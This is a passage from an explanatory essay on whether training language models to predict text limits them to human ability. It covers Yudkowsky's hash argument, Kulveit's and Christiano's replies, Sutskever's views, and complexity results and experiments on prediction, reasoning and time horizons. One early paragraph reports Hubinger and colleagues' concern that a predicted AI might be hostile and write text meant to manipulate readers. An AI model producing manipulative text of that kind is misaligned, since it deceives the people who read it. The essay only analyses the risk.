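Hubinger and colleagues got a different answer when they added the name of a research organisation, the Alignment Research Center, to the title. The model then generated a report of a full solution, outlined in general terms. The prompt had made a confident report more likely, but they couldn't tell whether this was the best solution the model could produce. These models were also post-trained, although the base model they tried likewise seemed to give a real solution a low probability.

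A prompt can make a correct proof much more likely and still leave a failed one far more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that of a million documents announcing a proof of a famous conjecture, one is correct. The prompt also includes the statement that three experts have checked the proof, which appears in the correct document and in one in a thousand of the others. About a thousand incorrect documents would still match the prompt, along with the correct one, so a perfect predictor would write a failed proof about 999 times in 1,000, even if it were able to write a correct one.

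A request for exceptionally good text, even one for the work of an imagined wise person, could also lead a model to predict what an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong one almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, if AI systems wrote only 1 per cent of documents but were 10,000 times as likely as people to write an exceptionally good one, the odds would be about 100 to 1 that an AI had written any such document. Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly that the predicted AI might be hostile and its text an attempt to manipulate the reader.

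One way around this might be to ask for a document from the future, when people may know more. But GPT-3.5 didn't seem to treat future dates as genuine. It often classified newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 as inauthentic, including some it had accepted with earlier dates, and it rejected at least one article dated 2050 but accepted it again when the date was 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on text in chronological order, or labelling each document with its date and web address, so that a model might learn to make real predictions about later text. They still think prompting has a limit, because a model asked for something that no conceivable human society could produce is practically certain to predict that an AI produced it.

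The objection seriously weakens Sutskever's proposal to ask the model for superhuman work, but not his claim about what the model might have learned. It also doesn't support a strict limit at human ability, because a prediction of an AI's work can be better than anything a person would write, to the extent that the model can predict that work.

### Sutskever in November 2025

By November 2025 Sutskever was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and was less optimistic about what prediction could achieve. In Patel's second interview with him, *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described the training text as something like "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he said the text was finite, and he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected current methods as a whole to "go some distance and then peter out".

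He thought the basic problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make. This matters for his earlier argument because a model must generalize well to work out from ordinary people's writing what an unusually wise person would do.

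It was only a partial reversal. In 2023 he had already told Patel that the data would run out one day and that this exact approach probably wouldn't lead all the way to general AI. He also didn't say in 2025 that models can't exceed the people they learn from. Models have kept improving since then, but their training now includes so much reinforcement learning that the improvement doesn't test his view of prediction.

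### A limit on samples

The matching argument is correct about text sampled in the ordinary way from a perfect model, but it doesn't limit what the model must be able to work out.

A version of the bat-and-ball puzzle with new prices shows the difference. Say a racket and a ball cost $2.30 together and the racket costs $1.70 more than the ball. The ball costs 30 cents, but the tempting wrong answer is 60. If 40 per cent of people answer "30 cents" and the rest "60 cents", a model that has never seen this puzzle has to give the two answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to match them. To do that it has to work out both answers, while each person works out only one. The model's sampled answers would be wrong 60 per cent of the time, even though it had computed the right answer every time. Reinforcement learning with an answer key could quickly train it to give the right answer most of the time.

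Some uses of a model don't require it to write better than people. In the example of the new disease, a perfect model's sampled case notes would look like the doctors' notes. But the probability it gave to "fever" before the fever appeared would be a better forecast than any doctor could make. Anyone could read that probability directly, or estimate it by sampling a hundred continuations of a patient's notes and counting how many mention a fever.

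Selection also gets past the limit when somebody can check the answers. If the people who attempt a certain proof succeed once in a thousand tries, so will a perfect model of them. A computer can draw a thousand attempts from the model, with a 63 per cent chance that at least one is valid, and a proof checker can then pick out any that are. The average attempt is no better than a person's, but the system succeeds far more often than a person making a single attempt.

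## The case that the training task does not settle what a model learns

The hash example and the matching argument both concern perfect predictors, which nobody has built. Jan Kulveit accepts that predicting text has no ceiling, but thinks we can infer little from this about any real model. He gave his reasons in April 2023 in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, and readers were still debating them in reviews of the post more than a year later.

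### Comparing a task with a creature

Yudkowsky wrote that the task GPTs train on is harder than "being an actual human". Kulveit called this a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing. One task can be harder than another, but a human being isn't a task.

The obvious fix is to find a task that the human brain is working on. Kulveit suggested predicting what the senses will register next. Many neuroscientists think the brain learns partly by doing this, and their theory is called predictive coding. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, the brain keeps guessing what it is about to see, hear and feel, and adjusts its connections when it guesses wrong. Knowing about tigers helps someone who meets one predict the pounce, the roar and the pain.

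Kulveit argued that this task has no upper limit on difficulty either, using the example of a friend who analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson. The friend's brain had to model a vast number of particle collisions, and the detectors and computers that process them, to predict those data.

Another way to repair the comparison is to set a pass mark for each task. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting one's own vision well enough to live a normal life, but this compares a nearly perfect score with an ordinary one. If the pass marks are set at levels that real systems reach, neither task is clearly harder. People would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 would fail at the human task at a human level. Kulveit remarked that a phone can easily remember a random 50,000-digit number and a person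 can't, which tells us very little about either.

Another commenter objected that nobody performs brain surgery on a person who makes a bad prediction, whereas training alters a model whenever it predicts badly. Kulveit answered that the brain alters itself too. To show that a hard task doesn't make anyone smarter, he then told the commenter to prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, within five minutes for a million dollars. The commenter admitted to being no smarter afterwards, but had predicted their own senses rather well by sitting in a quiet room for those five minutes. Kulveit's comparison leaves out that a person can make prediction easier by choosing a quiet room, while a model in training has to predict whatever text comes next.

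### Where a limited model spends its effort

Kulveit calls the problem of rationing computation "cognitive economy". Some invented figures show how it might work in training. Suppose a model learns a small punctuation rule that saves 0.01 bits on one token in every hundred. Over 15 trillion tokens, the rule saves 1.5 billion bits. If the same text contains a million hashes printed before their passwords, learning to crack them all would save 256 bits each, or about 0.26 billion bits in total. The punctuation rule saves nearly six times as many bits and takes a tiny fraction of the computation.

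Kulveit's example of wasted effort is predicting "mongo", the last of Yudkowsky's random words. Kulveit wrote that a mind able to give that word a 20 per cent chance, perhaps after reading everything the speaker had ever posted, would belong in "the realm of weird and incomprehensible Gods". He said much the same about predicting people's random mistakes.

The possible reductions in loss support him. A predictor that treats all 26 letters as equally likely has a loss of 23.5 bits on the five letters of "mongo". Knowing which letters tend to follow which might cut that to about 15 bits, and the same knowledge helps with every unfamiliar name on the internet. Giving the word a 20 per cent chance would cut the loss to 2.3 bits, but that would require an extremely detailed model of one speaker's mind, which would help predict very little other text.

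However, Yudkowsky used the example to argue that a mind able to predict a speaker this well could play the speaker convincingly while being far more intelligent than the speaker. Kulveit's reply is about whether training would ever produce such a mind, which Yudkowsky hadn't claimed, so it doesn't affect his point.

One reader saw no reason to think that existing designs could ever predict so well with a realistic size and amount of data, and thought it was Yudkowsky's job to show that this was plausible. Another expected a network to memorise very hard sequences that appeared more than once in training, instead of learning to work them out. A defender of the post replied that a system wouldn't need to reverse hashes to be dangerous. That is true, but it also means that the difficulty of reversing hashes is poor evidence of how dangerous real models will be.

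Training a model to predict text might also use its limited capacity on the wrong thing. In the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every chess game between humans and none played by computers. titotal said it would mostly learn to predict how Magnus Carlsen would play at his best, and would lose badly to Stockfish, a chess program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that if the game records named the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor might play White at a superhuman level when given a record that began by saying White won. titotal couldn't rule out that such a model would beat the best human, but thought predicting human games was a very inefficient way to become good at chess. That inefficiency is a good reason to expect less from a given amount of computation, but it doesn't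 show that a model can't exceed human ability.

### The dispute over the argument's validity

Yudkowsky defended the post as a reply to people who believe that these models cannot exceed human level, a view that some well-informed people held. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described skilled Google engineers who said that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is human-level, and who conceded when they heard the hash example.

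Kulveit agreed that they were wrong, but thought the post argued against them badly. He preferred an argument like Nardo's, in which the universe produces the text on the internet, and added that it also produces a person's sensations. On this view, the difficulty of the task limits neither people nor models, so comparing them means looking at how they work and what constraints they have.

The disagreement came up again in LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, in which readers vote on which have lasted best. Kulveit wrote that the post showed the community was unable to recognise "locally invalid reasoning", because the author's fame and the correct conclusion had outweighed the bad argument. The term comes from Yudkowsky's own essay *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*. A step in a proof is locally valid if it produces only true statements from true statements, whether or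 not the final conclusion is true.

Kulveit rejected the inference that, because the training task is "different from and harder than" being a human, it would be surprising if GPTs thought as humans do. A defender of the argument replied that Kulveit had misread a claim about incentives as a comparison of two tasks. Kulveit said he had never denied that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, and that he objected only to the inference.

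He seems to be right that a harder task needn't call for a different kind of thinking. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is harder than multiplying two-digit numbers, but people use the same method for both. Another reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* noted that how the tasks differ should matter here, rather than which is harder. The same reviewer thought that more than human intelligence would help with the task of being a human too, since more intelligent people are better at it. The post still ranked 36th of 214 in the *voting results for the 2023 review*.

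Whether language models think like people is a question for researchers who look inside them. Kulveit thought a model's design and limits could lead it either to think as a person would or to predict people in a very inhuman way. Astral Codex Ten describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line on spirals in a six-dimensional space, and rotates them to compare the position with the expected length of the line. People don't consciously do this when they type, but the essay also cites research suggesting that the brain cells that track a person's location use similarly odd geometry. Strange inner workings therefore don't prove that a system thinks differently from people.

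### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with much of Yudkowsky's post but doubted that the task's difficulty mattered much, since GPT-4 was far from the best possible score. He guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on its task was probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task. When a commenter asked why difficulty shouldn't matter for a system far from the limit, Christiano answered by describing a game.

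Rock-paper-scissors could be played with each player seeing the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. The scheme would have to add random padding to each message, or a player could encrypt all three moves and see which one matched. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a program that picks moves at random wins a third of its games, so a trained program that also wins a third has shown no skill at codebreaking or anything else.

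Against an opponent choosing at random, a player who can't break the code has a log loss of 1.58 bits per predicted move, while a codebreaker has a log loss of zero. We can't infer anything about a player still at 1.58 bits from how hard it is to reach zero.

The analogy works against inferring a model's ability from the hardest parts of its task, but the encrypted game offers almost nothing to learn between guessing and breaking the code. Text has patterns at every level of difficulty, from spelling to the plots of novels, and a model can keep lowering its loss by learning them one after another. A language model's score is therefore better evidence of how much it has learned than a 33 per cent win rate in the game.

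### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or thinks by predicting what a person would say. The loss function can't settle which of these is true.

A model given the problem 17 × 24 could work out 408 inside the network and print it immediately, or it could write what a person would write, that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408. Each written step is easy to predict, and the result is right for the same reason it would be if a person had done it, because the method comes from the people the model predicts. Kulveit asked a similar question about how GPT-4 got its abilities. He expected that it had found some clever methods for itself because they helped it predict, and had picked up others because human text already reflected them.

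In Christiano's test, a model forecasts the outcome of a news story directly, and also by predicting the words of a person reasoning step by step about what will happen next. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. Christiano expected each approach to do better in some ways. Models have learned a great deal about how news stories go that people can't put into words, which helps the direct forecast, but he thought copying human steps was the most useful approach for most economically important work.

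The test should give a different result for a perfect predictor. Suppose analysts call 60 per cent of close elections correctly. A perfect predictor writing an analyst's column would name the right winner 60 per cent of the time, because it would reproduce the analyst's mistakes. But if it directly predicted the word after "The winner was", it could use patterns that analysts miss, and might be right 75 per cent of the time. A weak model might be right 50 per cent of the time when predicting directly and 55 per cent when copying the analyst's steps. Christiano agreed that a model near the limit would hardly need the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then, which leaves the question to be settled by experiment.

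### Forecasting with and without written reasoning

The 2026 experiments provide only indirect evidence on this, because they mostly compare post-trained models with and without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning may have changed that reasoning a great deal, so it is no longer simply a prediction of what a person would write.

It is also hard to get a model to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning when it was supposed to give only the answer. They forced direct answers by writing the beginning of the answer for the model and cutting the model off after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models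 scored 2.7 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than when merely asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to give one. Written steps evidently account for much of the models' accuracy, even in some answers that researchers had counted as direct. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, which makes Christiano's test harder to run on them.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to his test, with research ideas in place of news stories. Qwen3 did about 5 points better in its thinking mode, and GPT-5 improved as its thinking budget grew, but by less each time. Llama 3.1 had no comparable training in reasoning. When the researchers told it to reason first, its score fell from 30.0 to 27.4 per cent on one test set but rose from 12.8 to 36.3 per cent on another, so the evidence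 against copying human steps is mixed. On the second set, Qwen3 scored under 3 per cent without reasoning, so low that many answers probably failed for some reason other than poor judgement.

On that second test set, a small Qwen3 model given further training to forecast directly scored 63.4 per cent, while four versions trained to reason first scored between 56.5 and 67.5 per cent. Direct training is still next-token prediction, and it brought the model within 4.1 percentage points of the best score without any written reasoning steps.

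Reasoning can also improve a model's answers while making its probabilities worse. *System1-Arena* (2026) tested 29 models on 13 kinds of decision, and forecasting was the hardest for 25 of them. Across all the tasks that didn't require acting as an agent, letting Qwen3.8-27B reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy from 70.2 to 75.6 per cent. But its Brier score, which measures the squared gap between predicted probabilities and what happened, worsened from 0.391 to 0.430.

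*LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression* (January 2026), a paper on forecasting series of numbers, offers a possible explanation. In one of its examples, a model needed written reasoning to spot an abrupt change in a series. In another, with data from San Diego, the forecasts made after reasoning all repeated a single pattern, while those made without it varied more. Reasoning tends to narrow the forecasts to one account of what is going on, which helps if that account is right, but a good forecast also has to allow for other possibilities.

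Written reasoning helped even less with predicting individual people. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how particular people would answer survey questions. Turning on thinking mode changed accuracy by no more than 2 points and made the models take 3 to 21 times as long. Predicting a particular person's answers is close to what models do in pretraining, but people may answer surveys without much reasoning, so there may have been few useful steps to copy.

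A model's direct prediction can sometimes capture something that its written reasoning misses. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) gave GPT-4o a puzzle in which a rule that turned one number into another might also turn the second back into the first. Where the evidence for this pattern was strong, GPT-4o gave the right number a next-token probability of 98.7 per cent. When told to think step by step, it guessed among the numbers that fitted the examples. The direct predictions were right only 21.4 per cent of the time overall, and the researchers warn that comparing them with the step-by-step answers doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but GPT-4o still made its best predictions on this puzzle without writing out steps.

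## When the next token is harder to compute than the text was to write

A hash followed by its password is easier to write than to predict, but this is only one contrived example. Theoretical computer scientists have studied the general difference in difficulty between writing and predicting since at least 1994, and researchers have recently begun to measure it in neural networks.

### Producing a text and computing its probability

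Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, distinguished two kinds of program for a source of random strings. A generator turns random bits into strings with the right frequencies. An evaluator takes a string and gives the probability that the source would produce it. A writer only has to generate text, but a language model also acts as an evaluator, because multiplying its next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. So if a source has no fast evaluator, no fast program can get all its next-token probabilities exactly right.

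Suppose a program secretly flips three coins, A, B and C, and prints two digits. The first digit is 1 if A or B came up heads, and the second is 1 if B or C did. Printing the digits takes almost no work, but finding the probability of "11" requires counting the coin outcomes that produce it. Four of the eight possible outcomes have B heads, and one more has B tails with A and C heads, so the probability is 5/8.

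With hundreds of coins and overlapping conditions, the counting becomes unmanageable. Kearns and colleagues proved that it can be #P-hard even if each digit depends on at most three coins. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. They also found a fast way to learn to imitate such a program perfectly by working out from its output which digits share coins. A learner can therefore know exactly how a text was produced but be unable to calculate its probability.

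Naor showed in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* that the reverse is also possible, since for some sources a fast evaluator is easier to learn than a generator. This can't happen with a next-token predictor, because anyone who has one can generate text by sampling from it, so predicting every next token correctly is always at least as hard as producing the text.

### Text that no efficient model can predict

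*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proved similar results for models that predict one symbol at a time. Its examples use logical formulas such as "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)". A solution makes each letter true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a solution is quick, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one, or even always tells whether one exists.

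Suppose each page contains a formula followed by one of its solutions. After reading the formula, a model has to predict whether the solution makes the variable A true or false. This requires determining whether any solution makes A true, which in general is as hard as determining whether a formula has a solution at all. Lin and colleagues proved that if a model's size and computation grow only polynomially with the length of the text, no amount of training can make it get all such probabilities right, or even within a fixed factor.

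Those pages are easy to check but not necessarily easy to write. Another of their constructions covers text that is easy to write. A program writes private notes, then publishes a text based on them. For example, it might pick a solution privately and publish only a formula that the solution satisfies. Telling whether the program could ever publish a given formula then means working out whether the formula has a solution. To compute the next-symbol probabilities, a predictor may have to add up the contributions of every set of notes that fits the page so far, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

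All this depends on an unproven assumption, roughly that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly, even with a moderate amount of help worked out in advance, such as a network's trained weights. Most computer scientists believe it. It implies that P ≠ NP, so proving it would also settle that famous problem.

The results also concern the hardest cases, so a model could fail on a few hard formulas and still have an excellent average log loss. Lin and colleagues note that most questions about the average difficulty of such problems remain open. Cryptography needs the stronger assumption that some functions are hard to reverse on typical inputs. With that assumption, one can prove a gap in average log loss.

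Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, did this for a function that rearranges the strings of $n$ bits, so that every output comes from exactly one input. If the input comes first, an efficient predictor has a loss of about $n$ bits on it and almost none on the output. If the output comes first, the predictor has a loss of at least $n$ bits on that and a further loss on the input. For any constant $c$, once $n$ is large enough,

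$$\text{loss(output, then input)} - \text{loss(input, then output)} > c\log_2 n$$

This is because a predictor with an average loss of $L$ bits on the input gives the right input a probability of at least $2^{-L}$ on average. If $L$ were only $3\log_2 n$, sampling from the predictor would find the right input about once in $n^3$ attempts, so the function wouldn't be hard to reverse. The guaranteed gap is much smaller than the 256 bits in the hash example because the proof uses only a weak assumption about how hard the function is to reverse.

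These theorems support Yudkowsky's claim that predicting can be harder than writing, but they don't help much in working out what models will learn, because training can't produce an efficient predictor where none exists. The more interesting cases are those where prediction is harder than writing but still feasible.

### Two primes and their product

A line in the list of products and primes from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* might read "437, 19, 23", so the predictor would have to factor 437 to get the primes. If the line read "19, 23, 437" instead, the predictor would only have to multiply, as the writer did.

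Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained networks on almost exactly this comparison. They used primes below 100,000, which make about 46 million possible pairs. One network read lines with the primes first and the product last. An identical network read the same lines backwards, so it saw the product, then the larger prime, then the smaller one. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 25.5 bits per line in either direction. The networks' losses, converted to bits, were:

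| Part of the line | Primes first | Product first |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 12.96 | 0.03 |
| Larger prime | 12.51 | 12.13 |
| Product | 6.56 | 31.10 |
| Total | 32.03 | 43.26 |

The network that read the primes first predicted them as well as possible and learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The network that read the product first learned almost nothing about factoring. The product determines both primes, so a perfect predictor would have had zero loss on the larger prime, but seeing the product reduced this network's loss by less than 1 bit. Once it had the larger prime, it could divide to get the smaller one almost perfectly.

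A computer can easily factor numbers this small, since trying every prime below 100,000 takes at most 9,592 divisions. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the hardness of factoring, but the network's failure must come from limits on what it could compute in one pass, or learn to compute. Factoring a product of primes hundreds of digits long is hard enough to protect encrypted messages, and no predictor we know how to build could do it.

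### Ordinary text read backwards

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the same comparison on ordinary web text. They trained pairs of networks with 405 million weights on about 27 billion tokens each, one predicting the next token and the other the previous one. In English, the loss was 4.15 bits per token forwards and 4.19 backwards, a difference of 0.76 per cent. In French, the backward loss was 2.65 per cent higher.

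A perfect predictor would have the same total loss in either order, as with the hash and its password. So at least 0.03 bits per token of the backward English network's loss must have come from its own limitations. The result doesn't give a minimum for the forward network, which could have had equally large shortcomings of other kinds.

The gap was small, but forward prediction did better in all eight languages of the main tests. Its advantage grew when the networks were larger or could see more text at once. The smallest English network, with 4.9 million weights, did slightly better backwards. This suggests that the difference comes from connections across long stretches of text, which small networks miss. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that relationships that are simple in one direction are usually more complicated in reverse, and that languages may have evolved to be easy to learn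 forwards. That is plausible, but their evidence comes from artificial languages.

So people normally write in the order that is easier to predict, and ordinary prose can't be much like a list of products followed by their factors. Some passages may still be hard to predict. For example, a news story gives the result before the events that led to it, and a detective story gives the clues before the culprit's name.

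A network can also learn more when the data comes in a harder order. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final position, which follows from them by simple bookkeeping. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out which moves could have led to it. With enough computation, the second format led to a higher loss, but the network learned more from it. After further training, that network did as well as the other at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

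### Learning more than the source contains

Finzi and colleagues measure how much a network has learned with a quantity they call epiplexity. Imagine sending someone a set of data in two parts: a program that predicts the data, then whatever the program failed to predict. A longer program may leave less to send afterwards. Among programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, the best one minimises the total:

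$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity. The second term is the loss that remains. A file of random passwords has a large remaining loss and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn. A page that repeats one word has very little of either.

Finzi and colleagues show that when computation is limited, a model may have to learn things that the source of its text didn't contain. The matching argument for a human ceiling seems to rule this out, since its premise is that the best possible predictor of a source is a copy of the source. Finzi and colleagues quote a 2019 talk in which Sutskever pointed out that a model that predicts the murderer's name in a mystery must have worked it out from the clues. The novelist may have picked the murderer first and never done that detective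 work.

One of their experiments is a simple version of this. A program has a table that gives the probabilities of what follows each of eight symbols. It writes 512 symbols according to the table, but publishes the table with some entries missing. A good predictor has to look up the published entries and estimate the missing ones from what has followed each symbol so far. The networks learned to do both and reached the lowest loss that theory allows, even though the program only looks up probabilities and contains no method for estimating them.

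In a harder version, a fixed rule updated a row of 32 cells, each on or off, four times. The network was given the starting row with some cells hidden and had to predict the final row. It could again reach the lowest possible loss, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every possibility and ruling out those that didn't fit. This is a small-scale version of searching for a password. It shows that a network can learn to search by training on prediction, but that the required computation quickly becomes impractical.

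A predictor may also need to learn more than the source contained because it has too little computation to do what the source did. When networks had to predict many steps of another simple rule at once, they learned about the larger patterns that formed and what happened when these collided, partly because they had too little computation to apply the rule at every step. Given enough computation, a version that could work through the steps one at a time eventually switched to applying the rule itself, and its epiplexity fell sharply.

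Finzi and colleagues think there is no general limit to how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that wrote the data, but they haven't proved it. A longer program also isn't necessarily more intelligent, and people can estimate frequencies too. These results don't contradict the matching argument about samples, since a perfect model of the 512 symbols would still write sequences just like the source's. But they refute the idea that a model can only learn skills that its source used.

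### Hours of writing and one pass of prediction

People often spend hours writing a page, but a standard network has to predict each token using a fixed number of layers. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a rough guess of 200 steps for GPT-4 to predict each word of a rap battle that took somebody an hour to write. The network can also use what it computed while reading earlier tokens, but it can't carry out a longer chain of dependent steps than its layers allow.

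Most tokens in carefully edited text don't take an hour's thought to predict. Good editing usually makes a text easier to follow, and often more predictable. The hard tokens are mostly in places like a punchline that a comedian rewrote twenty times, or an odd-looking definition in a proof that turns out two pages later to be exactly what was needed.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested how well 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, complete tasks without a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They compared the results with how long people take to do the same tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. The length of task that models complete half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the data are consistent with a doubling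 time of anywhere from about six months to nearly two years. A language model estimated some of the human times.

In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that the model's time horizon had jumped to probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is shaky because GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, and the test had too few hard tasks to show where it would fail. To get an estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that it would fail all of them.

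The scores on real tasks are better evidence. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-6 Astra solved 77 per cent. On chess puzzles the score rose from 34 to 78 per cent. Scores rose less on sudoku, from 25 to 31 per cent, and on crosswords, from 14 to 24 per cent, perhaps because filling a grid takes a lot of trial and error.

A single pass through a modern network can therefore do work that takes a person many minutes, at least on some problems. This makes the limit on computation per token less severe than the comparison with an hour's writing suggests. But the tested models had extensive post-training and were answering questions, so the tests don't show how much of this ability a model would learn just from predicting text.

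Current models also don't use all the computation available to them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that adding a meaningless count from 1 to 500 after each question raised the competition mathematics score by 12 points. An earlier test, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found a gain from 45 to 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition problems. The theoretical paper *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) argues that filler can't raise the limit on what a model can do in one pass, because its content is fixed in advance and carries no intermediate results. These gains and this argument can both be true if the models were well below that limit without filler.

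### Reasoning before each token

Another way around the limit is to let a model write out its reasoning before it predicts each token. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave text from competition mathematics to a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason. At each chosen position, the model wrote several separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess at what came next. They used reinforcement learning to reward the guesses that matched the text.

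They then tested it on 200 held-out samples, using only positions where the next token was uncertain. The scores are top-1 accuracy, in per cent:

| Method | Easier tokens | Medium | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Reasoning first, before this training | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning first, after this training | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Trained reasoning improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, enough to match a model that was more than twice as large but predicted directly. The model probably scored very low before training because it misinterpreted the task. It had learned to solve problems, which is different from guessing the next word of somebody else's solution.

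This is decent evidence that thinking first can help with prediction, but the gain is modest and some of it may have another cause. The trained model had extra practice on competition mathematics that the direct predictor it was compared with did not. Top-1 accuracy also doesn't measure whether the rest of the probabilities improved. Reasoning should help most in mathematics, and the method would probably do much less for predicting which adjective a novelist chose. It can also take thousands of tokens of reasoning to predict a single token.

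*RLP* (2025) describes a reward that fits log loss better. The model writes a short thought, and its reward is the increase in the log probability of the token that actually came next:

$$r = \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{thought}) - \log_2 \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the prediction of a slightly older copy of the model that hasn't seen the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the right token from 1/4 to 1/2, the reward is 1 bit. A thought that makes the model confident in the wrong token gets a negative reward. This would work on any text because it needs no answer key.

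Next-token training can fail to teach a network a calculation that was trivial for the writer of the text, even when the network can learn it another way. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a network trained to say whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones, which a child could do by counting. The network's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent during next-token training, no better than chance, but rose as soon as reinforcement learning began.

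### What no predictor could know

Some loss would remain however intelligent the predictor was. If someone rolls a die and writes down the result, the loss on that number is 2.58 bits on average. If a stranger writes "My sister's name is" and a thousand names are equally likely, the loss is about 10 bits. A clever predictor might guess the writer's age and country from the spelling and narrow the list to a hundred names, which would reduce the loss by 3.3 bits. It can't remove the rest if the text has no other clues to the name.

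A secret adds at most the information it contains to a perfect predictor's total loss, however much of the text depends on it. The sister's name adds 10 bits the first time it appears and nothing after that, if the writer always uses the same name. A secret can add far more to the loss of a predictor with limited computation, as in the hash example.

This makes the unavoidable loss very hard to measure. Claude Shannon estimated it with a game in which people guessed text one letter at a time. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) recounts that they often needed only one or two guesses, which suggested that English contains little more than 1 bit of information per letter, compared with over 4 if each letter were independent of the rest. Because this estimate comes from human guesses, a better predictor might lower it.

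Researchers also estimate a floor from the way loss falls as models grow. They fit a formula such as

$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\alpha} + \left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

to the losses of many models, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. As $N$ and $D$ increase, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave $E$, which people often call the irreducible loss.

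The name is misleading because $E$ is the level that one kind of model seems to be approaching on one kind of text. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output looks random, is almost as unpredictable to any efficient predictor as real coin flips. A fitted $E$ would include both as noise, although a predictor with unlimited computation could work out the pseudorandom part. It could also include patterns that current models miss but a better-designed model would find.

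There doesn't seem to be a good measurement of how much better-than-human inference would help in predicting ordinary text. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of up to 160 million weights on web text, and the networks learned a tiny fraction of the information in the data. The rest was effectively random to them. But those networks were very small by current standards, and a larger model could predict some of what they couldn't.

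Even a tiny share could matter. Suppose only one token in a thousand contains a clue that people miss, and using it would save 2 bits. The average loss would fall by 0.002 bits per token, which would be hard to notice next to a loss of about 4 bits, like that of the English network above. Over 15 trillion tokens, though, the savings would add up to 30 billion bits, 20 times what the small punctuation rule in the earlier example would save. Because a model's capacity is limited, whether it learns to use such clues depends on whether a few general skills cover most of them.

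## How humans and language models compare as predictors of text

To find out whether language models pick up clues that people miss, researchers can give both the same text and compare their predictions. Even quite small models predict better than people. The reason isn't obvious, because the first models to do so wrote much worse than people do.

### Shannon's guessing game

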